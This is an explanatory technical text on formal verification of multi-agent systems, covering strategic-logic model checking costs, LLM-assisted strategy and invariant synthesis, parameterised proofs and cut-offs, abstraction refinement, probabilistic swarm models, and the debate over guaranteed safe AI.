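Because the backward algorithm fails here, a checker has to consider whole strategies. *I Would If I Could* (2026) summarises the method for agents without memory. The checker picks a uniform strategy, deletes every transition the strategy never uses, and runs an ordinary CTL check to test whether the property is true on all the remaining paths. The safe example has only two strategies to try, but an agent with three actions and 20 distinguishable situations has about 3.5 billion.

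### The cost of these checks

For ATL with full observation, model checking takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. Weak fairness assumptions, which the market needs, make it slower but still polynomial. Both bounds apply to a model that lists every state and transition. Engineers usually write a compact description instead, and a description with 30 yes-or-no variables can produce about a billion states.

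In strategy logic, formulas can refer to strategies by name. They can express, for example, a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy.

| What the tool checks | Cost when the model lists every state | Cost in a compact description |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, full observation | Linear | EXP-complete |
| ATL, partial observation, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
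| Strategy logic with knowledge, no memory | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |
| ATL, partial observation, perfect memory | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The abbreviations name classes of problems, and "complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. EXP problems can be solved in exponential time, and PSPACE problems can be solved with polynomial memory. Δ₂ᴾ problems can be solved in polynomial time if getting the answer to a problem such as SAT counts as one step. P^NEXP is like Δ₂ᴾ, except that the one-step answers cover problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, such as a strategy for an exponential number of states. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time and a polynomial number of switches between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy".

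The results for compact descriptions, covering partial observation and strategy logic, date from October 2026. He and colleagues corrected an earlier result by Huang, Chen and Su, who had placed ATL with partial observation in a class called NEXP. The earlier argument that the problem was hard used a single-step formula, for which polynomial memory is enough, and the argument for the NEXP upper bound established only the weaker bound AEXP(poly). The correction changes little for engineers, since both classes are intractable in the worst case. Their finding about single-step questions, such as "can the group make this true next?", is more useful. In a compact description, this question is PSPACE-complete in the objective version but P^NEXP-complete, and therefore harder, in the subjective version, which describes what agents can reliably do.

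With partial observation and perfect memory, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. Tools avoid this by limiting memory or by assuming full observation. Any strategy that works for agents with a partial view also works for agents that see everything, so if a check that assumes full observation finds no strategy, none exists. However, the agents may be unable to follow a strategy that the check does find, as with the safe.

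### What MCMAS and ATL\*AS can handle

According to *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), symbolic checkers such as MCMAS could handle about 10¹⁵ states or more, roughly the number that 25 agents with four possible states each would produce. *MCMAS-SLK* (2014) describes an extension of MCMAS that supports strategy logic with knowledge. The extension was about as fast as MCMAS on simpler formulas, and the size of its decision diagrams was the main obstacle to better performance.

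The number of states is a poor guide to running time once formulas become more complex. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, present a checker for ATL\*, a version of ATL in which any LTL formula can follow the strategy operator. They compared it with MCMAS-SL[1G], another extension of MCMAS, on processes that compete for a shared resource. The property was that each process has a strategy to ensure that it never waits forever:

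| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 s | 0.2 s |
| 4 | 49 | 3.2 s | 234 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21 s | 60,851 s |

The older tool needed almost 17 hours for a model with 257 states. ATL\*AS benefits from better methods for turning formulas into automata and for solving the resulting games.

The tool is faster still on runs that end after a finite number of steps, often by several orders of magnitude. On a model of agents that control a counter, it checked more than 3 million states in under an hour and a half. A version that stored states one by one took over 27 hours to check nearly 500,000. The length of the formula limited the tool more than the number of states did. For a model with about 1,000 states, ATL\*AS could check that two agents can make a counter pass through up to 18 values in order. With 19 values, every program it used to translate formulas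 ran out of resources.

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled an attack on five servers, with two defenders who share a budget. They looked for the smallest budget with which the defenders could guarantee that no server remained compromised after ten steps. It was 10, 12 or 14 units, depending on the rule the defenders used to turn warning signs into a level of suspicion. Models with over a million states took less than an hour.

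These budgets are probably too low for real defenders, because ATL\*AS assumes full observation, whereas the defenders see only what their monitoring reveals. The researchers compensated by letting the level of suspicion limit which actions a defender may take. But a strategy can still choose among the permitted actions according to the attacker's hidden position, which a real defender would not know. The property is also weaker than it looks, because FG ¬compromised is true of a finite run whenever its last state is clean. Defenders who evict the attacker at the final step satisfy it even if the data has already gone. The printed formula also seems to cover only one of the five servers.

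### Letting a language model propose the strategy

A strategy that exists mathematically may be far too complicated to build. Natural ATL therefore considers only strategies written as a short ordered list of rules, such as "if the label says 1, enter code 1; otherwise enter code 2". The total size of the rules' conditions can be at most *k*. Exhaustive tools try every such list, and the number of lists grows very fast with *k*. With three actions and five symbols for writing conditions, the theoretical maximum rises from about 53 million lists for *k* = 3 to about 12 trillion for *k* = 4.

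In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Qwen3-32B, propose strategies instead. They checked the strategies with VITAMIN, a modular tool that accepts ordinary transition systems as well as interpreted systems and concurrent game structures (*VITAMIN*, 2024). The language model receives the system model, the goal and the bound, and writes a list of rules for each agent. VITAMIN checks the lists and accepts them only if they guarantee the goal. If they don't, the language model can try again with an explanation of the failure.

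This pipeline handled a model with 50 states, a group of 11 agents and a bound of 100 in about 200 seconds. An exhaustive tool took less than a second for six states but over five minutes for 12, and timed out at 14. The comparison somewhat overstates the language model's advantage, because an exhaustive search can also establish that no strategy exists.

Aruta and colleagues report 92% accuracy on 1,411 test cases, excluding 51 in which the language model's output was cut off. In 41 of the failures, VITAMIN rejected the proposed strategy. In another 72, the language model offered no valid strategy although the ordinary ATL check had found that one might exist. Some of these 72 may be correct, because that check ignores the limit on strategy size, and there may have been no strategy within the limit. A designer can trust every strategy that this method accepts, but should treat "none found"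 as inconclusive.

### When the probabilities are estimates

All these checks treat the model's transitions as certain. In many systems the outcome of a move is partly random, and designers have only estimates of the probabilities. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) studies strategies that must still work if the estimates are somewhat wrong.

In one example, two companies use a river, and at each step each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. If both treat it, the water quality rises, and if neither does, it falls. If only one does and the quality is normal, it is equally likely to rise or fall. Suppose company 1 must be able to guarantee at least a 50% chance of high quality after one step. It can do so by treating its wastewater, because the chance is then 50% if the other company discharges and 100% if it doesn't.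 But if each estimated probability may be off by 5 percentage points, the chance could be only 45%, and no other move does better. Company 1 then can't guarantee 50%, although a check that took the estimates as exact would have passed.

Berthon and colleagues also let several probabilities depend on the same unknown quantity. For example, if low rainfall makes every bad outcome more likely, treating the errors as unrelated would miss the connection. Their agents have partial observation, so the researchers keep the problem decidable by limiting memory, making each strategy a small automaton with a fixed number of internal states. Such an automaton can track more than the last few observations, such as whether the number of bad readings so far is odd or even.

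When the errors are independent and have a fixed limit, the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, because a checker can guess a strategy and then look for probabilities and opposing moves that defeat it. The same upper bound holds for a fixed number of shared unknowns, but with an unlimited number the problem falls in a much harder class of problems about real numbers. These results are mostly upper bounds on complexity, for models that list every state. Berthon and colleagues provide no tool and consider it too early to implement the existing methods for robust strategies in multi-agent systems.

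## Proving properties for any number of agents

A market that passes every check with three sellers may still fail with four, and its designer usually doesn't know how many sellers will join. To prove a property for any number of sellers, designers can write a deductive proof, combine separate guarantees about each agent, or find one small system whose result also holds for all larger ones.

### Numbered locks

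Two agents that took two locks in the same order could not deadlock. Suppose now that *n* agents share any finite number of numbered locks. Each agent takes the locks it needs one at a time in ascending order, and releases them all before it finishes. The proof rests on an invariant:

*Whenever an agent waits for a lock, that lock has a higher number than every lock the agent already holds.*

This is true at the start, when no agent holds a lock. Taking a lock keeps it true, because the agent's next request must be for a lock with an even higher number. Releasing locks cannot make it false. It therefore holds in every reachable state, for any number of agents.

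Now suppose the agents deadlock. Some unfinished agent is waiting for lock ℓ₁, which another agent holds. The holder hasn't finished, since finished agents hold no locks, so it must be waiting too, for a lock ℓ₂. By the invariant, ℓ₂ is higher than ℓ₁. Whoever holds ℓ₂ is waiting for a higher lock again, and so on. There are only *n* agents, so this chain must eventually come back to an agent already on it. Around that circle, the lock numbers would have to rise at every step and yet return to where they started:

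ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ < … < ℓₖ < ℓ₁

No numbers can do this, so the agents cannot deadlock.

The proof works for any *n*, but it assumes that agents wait only for locks. If an agent holding lock 5 waits for a message from an agent that is waiting for lock 5, neither can continue. The proof also doesn't show that every agent waiting for a lock eventually gets it, because other agents may keep taking the lock first.

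### Finding an invariant

A proof like this relies on an inductive invariant, which is true in every initial state, is preserved by every step, and implies the safety property. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* that checking a candidate is much easier than finding one, which often takes experts weeks or months.

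The property itself is usually too weak to prove by induction. In one example, several nodes vote on whether to commit a change, and a coordinator then tells them to commit or abort. A flag is set if any node votes no or crashes. Part of the safety property is that no node aborts unless the flag is set. This holds in a state where the coordinator has told a node to abort, the flag is not set, and no node has aborted yet, but that node's next step violates it. The protocol can never reach this state, but the proof fails until someone adds a clause that excludes it.

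Cao and colleagues first asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, for the whole invariant, and gave it a counterexample after each failure. The model made 44 attempts before time ran out. Many of its clauses were correct, but a single clause that is too strong makes the whole invariant invalid, and the counterexamples didn't show which clause to fix. Their tool, IC3Syn, instead finds one bad state at a time, asks the model for clauses that exclude it, and tests each clause before keeping it. This took two calls to the model and less than three minutes.

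The tool found invariants for all 29 protocols in the study. It had searched only small instances, so Cao and colleagues then used TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+, to prove that each invariant is inductive for instances of any size.

The invariants can sometimes be simpler. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) gives proofs for Raft and several variants of Paxos, protocols that computers use to reach agreement. The proofs proceed in stages and use simpler conditions than a single inductive invariant would need.

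### Combining guarantees

Compositional verification divides the proof among the agents. Each agent's guarantee states what it will do as long as certain assumptions about the other agents hold. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (2024) makes explicit that an agent has no obligations if an assumption fails. The designer derives the property of the whole system from the guarantees, without examining the agents' internal workings.

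Jonker and Treur proposed such a method in 1997. Engelfriet, Jonker and Treur, in *Compositional Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Temporal Multi-Epistemic Logic*, illustrate it with two agents that have to identify an object. Agent A sees the object from below and agent B sees it from the side. If A sees a circle and B sees a square, the object is a cylinder. The main guarantees are:

- A looks at the object and asks B what it sees.
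- The environment returns a result to any agent that looks.
- B answers every request it receives.
- A names the object once it has both views.

These imply that A eventually names the object, provided that messages arrive. The designer can later replace B with a different program, and the proof for the whole system still holds as long as the new B answers requests.

Guarantees are easy to combine wrongly. Suppose A guarantees to send its view after receiving B's, and B guarantees to send its view after receiving A's. One could carelessly assume that B sends to show that A does, then use A's message to show that B does. But both agents could wait forever without breaking their guarantees. The original example avoids this problem because A's request depends on nothing else.

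Circular assumptions can be sound for safety properties when each agent's guarantee depends only on what has happened earlier. If each agent guarantees to follow a rule as long as nobody has broken it so far, and nobody has broken it at the start, then nobody ever will, because the first agent to break it would violate its own guarantee.

Jonker and Treur proved their example by hand for 64 cases, since each agent could be active or merely reactive in observing, communicating and reasoning. When Engelfriet and colleagues put the proofs into a formal logic, they found that the parts combine safely if adding information never cancels an earlier conclusion. Specifications often assume that anything not mentioned stays as it was, which breaks this condition because another component may mention it. Engelfriet and colleagues therefore state explicitly when each fact persists, and keep all the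 rules about a fact in one component. They had no tools to help build the proofs. Brazier, Cornelissen and colleagues applied the approach to a negotiation between one agent and many others in *Compositional Verification of a Multi-Agent System for One-to-Many Negotiation*. They remarked that designers hardly ever verified multi-agent systems in practice.

### Refining a specification

Designers can also start with the whole system and divide it up. One specification refines another if it allows only behaviour that the other allows, so anything true of every run of the original is true of every run of the refinement. In *Modular Multi-Agent Design*, Fisher, Dennis and Hepple extend this to replacing one agent with several. For example, the requirement "every order leads to a delivery" could become three requirements for three agents:

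G (order → F packed)

G (packed → F shipped)

G (shipped → F delivered)

Together they imply G (order → F delivered). If the agents send one another messages about each stage, the proof also needs the assumption that every message arrives.

However, refinement can remove possibilities. A buyer that rejects every offer may be a valid refinement of one that can accept or reject, but the formula EF accept(*S*) would no longer be true. Designers should recheck such properties after each refinement.

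### Flour on a shelf

GDT4MAS, a method by Mermet and Simon, automates more of the work. Designers describe each type of agent as a tree of goals, breaking goals into subgoals until single actions are enough. They specify what each goal must achieve, what each action does, and the invariants. Software then generates the proof obligations, the formulas that must be proved to show that the design is correct, and passes them to the theorem prover PVS.

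Mermet and Simon's *Using Proof Failures to Help Debugging MAS* gives an example in which producers turn wheat into flour and put it on a shelf with room for two pounds. A producer starts only if the shelf holds less than two pounds. It uses up a pound of its wheat, then adds a pound of flour to the shelf. A consumer takes two pounds at a time. The proof obligations are the same however many producers and consumers there are.

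The software generated 18 obligations, and PVS proved 16 of them. One of the other two was that adding flour never takes the stock above two pounds. PVS could not establish that the stock was still below two when the producer came to add its pound. Two producers can start while the shelf holds one pound and then each add a pound, making three. A test with one producer would never show this. When the designers locked the shelf from the start of a producer's work to the end, PVS proved every obligation.

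A proof can also fail when the specification is correct. With only one producer, the original design seems sound, because no other agent adds flour and the consumer can't act until there are two pounds on the shelf. PVS still fails to prove it, because the proof obligations allow any other agent to change the stock between the producer's two steps. A prover may also fail to prove a true formula, although Mermet and Simon expect most failures to come from mistakes in the specification.

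Designers don't have to prove everything. In *Using GDT4MAS as a Formal Support for Engineering Multi-Agents Systems*, Mermet and Simon suggest leaving the less critical parts informal. The result then depends on those parts being correct.

### Why no tool can settle every case

Parameterised model checking tries to prove automatically that a property holds for any number of agents. No algorithm can do this for all systems. One proof uses simple programs with two counters, where a program can raise each counter, lower it and test whether it is zero. Such programs can compute anything that a computer can, so no algorithm can always tell whether one of them will stop.

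Agents can imitate this program. One agent follows the instructions, and the number of other agents in a given state represents the value of a counter. If the agents can detect when a state is empty, they can also test a counter for zero. If the program stops, the imitation also stops in some system with enough agents. A tool that could always decide whether "the program never stops" holds for every number of agents would therefore solve a problem that no algorithm can solve.

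*Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) uses two-counter machines to show that verification is undecidable for an arbitrary number of identical processes that exchange messages in numbered rounds, although it is decidable for each fixed number. According to *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026), even safety is undecidable for processes that are arranged in a simple line and communicate only by joint steps.

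### Cut-offs

For more restricted systems, a small model can be enough. If *T*(*n*) is the system with *n* agents, a number *c* is a cut-off for a property *φ* when:

*T*(*c*) ⊨ *φ* if and only if *T*(*n*) ⊨ *φ* for every *n* ≥ *c*

The designer checks size *c* and any smaller sizes that matter, and the result at *c* then holds for every larger size. A cut-off needs a proof, because passing at sizes one, two and three does not rule out a failure at a larger size. The EV6 bug, for example, required four processors.

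*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* proves that cut-offs exist for identical agents under strict conditions. In each step, either one agent acts alone or all of them perform the same action together. The property must concern every run, and it cannot use the "next" operator, because that operator could be used to count the agents. Under these conditions, the cut-off is the number of different agents that the property refers to, often one or two.

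The proof shows that any violation in a large system also occurs in a small one, and vice versa. Removing the extra agents from a run of the large system leaves a valid run of the small one, because no agent needs a particular other agent in order to act. Adding extra agents that copy agent 1 turns a run of the small system into a valid run of the large one, because the extra agents are then ready whenever all the agents have to act together.

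In an example with robots on separate tracks, the property to check was that a robot that has halted knows every other robot is in the goal region. The extended version of MCMAS checked this for two robots in under 0.1 seconds, which was enough to determine whether the property held for any number of robots. Without the cut-off, the model checker couldn't even build the model for 90 robots within an hour.

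These conditions exclude the lock example. If agent 1 can reach a state in which it holds the lock, a copy of agent 1 can reach the same state at the same time, so such a system cannot guarantee that only one agent holds the lock.

Some systems let an agent take certain steps only while another agent is in a particular state, and this restriction can also give a cut-off. *Parametric disjunctive timed networks* (2025) explains that for simple questions about which states an agent can reach, the number of states in one agent's description is a cut-off, because a single agent can stay in the required state and keep the step available. If a small design change adds a time limit that forces agents to leave that state, many agents may have to take turns occupying it. This cut-off then no longer works, and a result that relied on it may not hold for every number of agents.

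### A foraging swarm

In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019) verify swarms whose robots act partly at random. Their abstract model keeps the exact states of the few robots that the property refers to. For the rest, it records which states contain at least one of them, but not how many. When one of these robots leaves a state, the model includes both the case where it was the last one there and the case where others remain.

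The abstract model includes every run of every swarm with more robots than it tracks exactly, plus some impossible runs. For example, after one robot has left the nest to search, the model records only that "resting" and "searching" are both occupied. It then allows two robots to finish searching, although only one had started. If an event's maximum probability is at most *p* in the abstract model, it is also at most *p* in all of these swarms. If the check fails, an impossible run may be the cause, so the designer cannot tell whether any real swarm exceeds the bound.

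In the foraging example, a resting robot leaves the nest with probability 0.5, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3 at each step. Food may be up to three steps away, and a robot gives up after three steps without finding any. The researchers tested several upper limits on the probability that the swarm brings back two units of food in time:

| Time limit in steps | Lowest limit that passed | Next lower limit, which failed |
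|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 25% |
| 8 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 75% |
| 12 | 95% | 90% |
| 14 | 99% | 95% |

A designer who needs a 60% chance within six steps therefore knows that no number of robots will achieve it. But the table doesn't show that any swarm reaches even 25%. Only one robot acts in each step, so steps don't measure clock time, and a thousand robots get no more moves in six steps than one robot does.

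The abstract model for this example had 277,593 states and took 48 seconds to build. When Lomuscio and Pirovano let robots search for four steps instead of three, the tool exceeded its 150-second limit. A model that covers any number of robots can still be too large because of each robot's behaviour.

### Labour, failed attempts and exclusions

| Method | What people supply | What a failed attempt shows | What the method excludes |
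|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive proof | The invariant and often much of the proof | The design, the invariant or the proof may be wrong | Little in principle, but the labour can be prohibitive |
| Compositional verification | Each agent's assumptions and guarantees | Which guarantee or connection needs attention, though it may be a false alarm | Agents that affect one another outside their stated interfaces |
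| Cut-off | A description of one agent, and the property | A real counterexample | Agents that break the conditions, including most that compete for locks |
| Counter abstraction | The same, with probabilities | Nothing certain | Properties that depend on exact numbers of agents |

A cut-off is the best choice when the agents meet its conditions. Most designs don't meet them, so it makes sense to model-check two or three agents first, which finds many errors with little effort, and to attempt a proof only once those checks pass.

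IronFleet, a 2015 Microsoft project, verified a version of Paxos down to runnable code. The project took about 3.7 person-years, according to *Federated Formal Verification* (2026). *Parameterized Verification of Deterministic MPI Programs* (2026) proves five message-passing programs correct for any number of processes, but people had to add many annotations to the code. Veil, a framework inside the proof language Lean, first tries to prove each obligation automatically and leaves the difficult ones to people. As of March 2026, Veil did not directly support liveness, according to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of how researchers verify consensus protocols.

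AI is taking over much of the proof writing. *Barnacle* (2026) presents a way of scheduling leaders in consensus protocols, with about 2,000 lines of AI-generated Lean proofs. Lean checks these proofs, so nobody has to read them, but people do have to read another 1,900 lines of definitions and theorem statements, since a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. A further 3,200 lines test the definitions on concrete cases, to guard against theorems that hold only vacuously.

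*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent also designs the protocol. The agent writes each candidate in Lean and tries to prove a safety property that human experts set beforehand. If it finds a counterexample instead, it has to work out whether the error is in the protocol or only in its Lean version, and people review the answer where necessary.

Most of this work concerns consensus protocols, whose participants follow fixed rules. There is less evidence for agents that reason about goals. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) uses Lean to verify some simple agent components, but leaves the agents' reasoning loops and a detailed comparison with model checking to future work.

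## Deciding how much detail the model keeps

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt model an emergency in which small aircraft spread out from a base to find a person on the ground and relay messages. They wanted to know the probability that the swarm finds this person within 30 minutes. An existing simulation moved the aircraft in steps of 50 milliseconds. The model uses steps of ten seconds, the time an aircraft needs to fly between neighbouring points on a grid, so it leaves out the positions between those points. The simulation launched an aircraft every 7.5 to 22.5 seconds. Allowing even two different gaps between launches made the model too large to check, so it launches one aircraft every ten seconds. The model also leaves out collisions, although 2.6% of the simulated aircraft had collided.

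Even this model was small enough to check exhaustively only with five, six or seven aircraft. For swarms of up to 20, the researchers estimated the probability from random runs. The results were close to those of the simulation for most swarm sizes.

Each of these simplifications reduced the model's fidelity, which is how closely its behaviour matches the real system's, to increase its analysability, which is how much can be established about it with the available time and memory. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the property being checked. A model without collisions may be good enough for estimating search times, but it is useless for checking that aircraft never collide, because the check would always pass. So it helps to state the properties before simplifying. In their 1997 check of NASA's Remote Agent, Havelund and colleagues simplified the code before choosing the properties, so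 they had to guess which details would matter.

### When a result carries over

An over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. The workflow graphs that Agentproof extracts are meant to be over-approximations, since they treat every branch as possible. An under-approximation allows only things the real system can do, but perhaps not all of them. A model with three sellers is an under-approximation of a market with up to ten, if the other seven can stay silent.

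| Result of the check | Over-approximation | Under-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| "Always *p*" passes | The real system satisfies it too | The real system may still violate it |
| "Always *p*" fails | The counterexample may be false | The counterexample is real |
| "*p* is possible" passes | The path to *p* may be false | The path to *p* is real |
| "*p* is possible" fails | *p* is impossible in the real system | *p* may still be possible |

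To build an over-approximation, a designer can merge real states that differ only in unimportant details. Let *h*(*s*) be the simplified version of a real state *s*. The model needs two things:

- If *s* is an initial state of the system, *h*(*s*) is an initial state of the model.
- If the system has a step from *s* to *t*, the model has a step from *h*(*s*) to *h*(*t*).

Every real run *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … then appears in the model as *h*(*s*₀), *h*(*s*₁), *h*(*s*₂), …. If the property depends only on details that *h* keeps, any real run that violates it also violates it in the model. So if every run in the model satisfies the property, every real run does too.

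Merging states can hide a deadlock. If the designer merges a state in which every agent is stuck with one in which some agent can still move, the merged state has a next step, so the checker misses the deadlock. To avoid this, *h* has to keep everything that determines whether an agent can move.

Many practical models leave out some real behaviour, such as collisions, and add some that cannot happen, such as instant movement. They are therefore neither kind of approximation, and neither a pass nor a counterexample automatically carries over to the real system. Checking such a model can still reveal errors if somebody compares each counterexample with the real design, as Havelund and colleagues did with the LISP code.

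### Refining the model after a false counterexample

Suppose a seller starts with at least two lamps, never restocks, and turns buyers away only when no lamps are left. The designer wants to check that the seller never turns away the second buyer. The starting stock has no upper limit, so the designer's model records only whether there are "some" lamps or "none". Selling a lamp when there are "some" can leave either "some" or "none", because the model doesn't record how many there were.

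The check fails. In the counterexample, the seller starts with "some", sells one lamp, has "none" left, and turns away the second buyer. To find out whether this can really happen, the designer replays it with actual numbers. The seller starts with at least two lamps, so at least one is left after the first sale, and the counterexample is false.

The replay also shows how to repair the model. The false step relied on a seller with exactly one lamp, but no seller starts with one. If the designer splits "some" into "one" and "more than one", a sale from "more than one" can no longer lead to "none", and the property passes for every starting stock of two or more. Checking the third buyer then produces a counterexample that goes from "more than one" to "one" to "none". This counterexample is real, because a seller with exactly two lamps would follow it.

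Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated this procedure:

1. Build a coarse over-approximation from the structure of the program.
2. Check the property. If it passes, stop, because the real program satisfies it.
3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample. Start with all the real initial states that match its first state, find everything they can reach in one step that matches its second state, and continue in this way.
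4. If some real state matches the end of the counterexample, report a real error.
5. If the set becomes empty on the way, find the merged state where this happened. Separate the real states that the replay had reached from those that could have taken the next step, and return to step 2.

The loop must end if the real program has finitely many states, because each round splits at least one merged state, but it may never end if the program has infinitely many. Even when the loop ends, it may have restored so much detail that the model is again too large to check. The conference version of *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* reports a successful test on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 10,000 lines of code.

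### NASA's event counter

In the code behind the Remote Agent's deadlock in flight, a task stored the value of an event counter and later went to sleep if the value hadn't changed. The real counter could grow without limit, but the one in the model returned to 0 after 2, so it counted modulo 3. Suppose the task stores the value when the real counter is at 4:

| Signals since then | Real values (stored, current) | Modulo 3 (stored, current) | "The counts are equal" |
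|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | True |
| 1 | 4, 5 | 1, 2 | False |
| 2 | 4, 6 | 1, 0 | False |
| 3 | 4, 7 | 1, 1 | False |

The model counts signals modulo 3, so three signals between two readings look like none. The model's task then goes to sleep, whereas the real task would continue. The model therefore includes a run that can't happen in the real program and leaves out one that can. Havelund and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had proved this simplification preserved errors. It probably did no harm here, because each of the two tasks needs a signal from the other to continue, which makes three signals between readings unlikely, and the deadlock that SPIN found needed only one signal.

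The group later built a tool that simplifies Java programs in a provably sound way. The user chooses which variables to remove and which true-or-false facts to keep instead. In this case the user removes the counters and keeps the fact "the counts are equal". The tool then works out how each step of the program affects that fact:

- When the task stores the current value, the fact becomes true.
- When a signal arrives while the fact is true, it becomes false.
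- When a signal arrives while it is false, it could become either. If the stored value were one ahead of the counter, the signal would make them equal.

The last rule is sound, but it adds impossible runs in which two signals look like none. Havelund and colleagues therefore kept a second fact, whether the stored value is at least as large as the counter. The task only copies the counter, so the stored value can never exceed it. If the two differ, the stored value is smaller, and another signal widens the gap. With both facts, the model is finite and three signals no longer look like none.

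The tool uses an automatic logic checker to work out these updates, so the user cannot accidentally make the model leave out real behaviour. But the user still has to choose useful facts, because a poor choice makes the model so coarse that the property fails in the model even if the real program satisfies it.

### A swarm model without space

For large swarms, designers often record how many robots are in each state instead of following each robot. Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, did this for up to 500 foraging robots, leaving out the time that robots spend avoiding one another. Their model also appears to replace chance with averages. If 100 robots are searching and each has a 50% chance of finding food, exactly 50 find it in the model, while in a real swarm it might be 40 or 60. Their result that the swarm's energy always stays above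 a certain level therefore covers many swarm sizes, but not cases where fewer robots than average find food.

Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues (2012), in *Property-driven design for swarm robotics*, kept the element of chance and used their model to design a swarm before programming any robots. The robots have to gather on one of two black spots on a white floor. They have no map and don't know where the others are, and either spot has room for all of them. The researchers stated two properties:

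- **Gathering:** all the robots are on the same spot at some moment in the first 1,000 seconds. They wanted to make the probability of this as high as possible.
- **Stability:** once the robots have gathered, they stay together for at least ten seconds with probability at least 0.67.

The model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each step depends only on the current state. Each state records how many robots are on spot A, on spot B and elsewhere. For 50 robots there are 1,326 states, compared with about 7 × 10²³ if the model tracked each robot separately. The model ignores space, so a robot can jump from anywhere on the white floor to either spot, with a probability equal to that spot's share of the floor. It also ignores collisions and robots blocking each other.

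In the first design, a robot stopped when it found a spot and then left with a fixed probability each second. The model checker PRISM searched for the best probability, which was 4% or 5% depending on swarm size. Even at the best value, the probability of gathering was 0.75 for 10 robots, 0.15 for 20 and less than 0.0001 for 50. The stability property failed for all three sizes. If each robot has a 5% chance of leaving each second, the chance that ten robots all stay for ten seconds is less than 1%.

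The researchers therefore changed the behaviour so that a robot was more likely to stay when it sensed more robots nearby. The probability of staying was a constant multiplied by the number of robots sensed, including the robot itself. (The printed formula uses the symbol for leaving, but the explanation fits only staying.) PRISM again found the best constant for each size. The stability property now passed, and gathering became much more likely. Brambilla and colleagues then programmed the behaviour in a physics simulator and ran it 100 times for each size:

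| Robots | First design, model | Redesign, model | Redesign, simulated runs that gathered in time | Model after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 100 of 100 | Not refitted |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 53 of 100 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.00009 | 0.25 | 2 of 100 | 0.01 |

The model greatly overestimated the probability of success for 20 and 50 robots. For ten robots it probably underestimated it, although Brambilla and colleagues describe that result as in line with the prediction. If the true probability were 0.95, the chance of all 100 runs succeeding would be less than 1%. The model therefore didn't give a reliable upper or lower limit on that probability.

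Brambilla and colleagues attribute the gap for larger swarms to interference, since robots lose time avoiding one another and those already on a spot can block others. The model matched the simulation after they lowered the probability of reaching a spot from 0.0625 to 0.0475 for 20 robots and to 0.041 for 50. But they chose those values to produce the match, so it is not evidence that the model is right. To test the refitted model, they would have needed to predict something new, such as the result for 30 robots.

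The published figures are also inconsistent, since the areas given for 20 robots imply a probability of 0.04, not 0.0625. If the areas are correct, the robots reached the spots more often than the geometry predicts, and interference cannot explain the gap for 20 robots.

The design may also have a fault that neither property covers. With ten robots, the best constant was about 0.22, so a robot that senses four others is certain to stay (0.22 × 5 is more than 1). This keeps a complete group together, but it would also keep two groups of five on separate spots forever. With 50 robots, ten on each spot would be enough to cause this. The researchers could have looked for this fault by checking AG EF gathered, which requires that gathering always remains possible.

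The model was still useful for comparing designs, though it was worse at predicting how often they would succeed. It showed that the first design was poor before anyone had programmed it, and for all three sizes the constant that was best in the model was also best in the simulation.

Finally, the researchers tested ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The robots gathered in time and stayed together in all 10 runs, though they gathered slightly more slowly than in the simulation. Ten successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, and the model's predictions had been least optimistic for groups of ten. The study includes no runs with 20 or 50 real robots. In a follow-up, Brambilla, Dorigo and Birattari (2014) also applied the method to foraging.

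### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

If a model of robots on an empty floor can be this far off, it is reasonable to doubt guarantees about power grids or laboratories. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes building such guarantees for powerful AI systems. The approach combines a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

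The verifier can treat the AI as a black box and check each output before it takes effect, so the proposal doesn't require anyone to understand the AI itself. The harder part is the world model, which should include every relevant effect and, where feasible, be an over-approximation. For example, it could allow a whole set of possible human behaviours, and the AI would have to be safe under all of them.

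Andrew Dickson's main objection is that any such proof concerns a simplified and uncertain model, and not the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by Nora Ammann, quotes this and several related objections. Dickson also argues that:

- A useful model needs detailed data about the initial state of the world, which is often unavailable.
- Existing successes concern software. The checks on the Perseverance Mars lander covered its programs, but not the physical landing or a faulty transistor.
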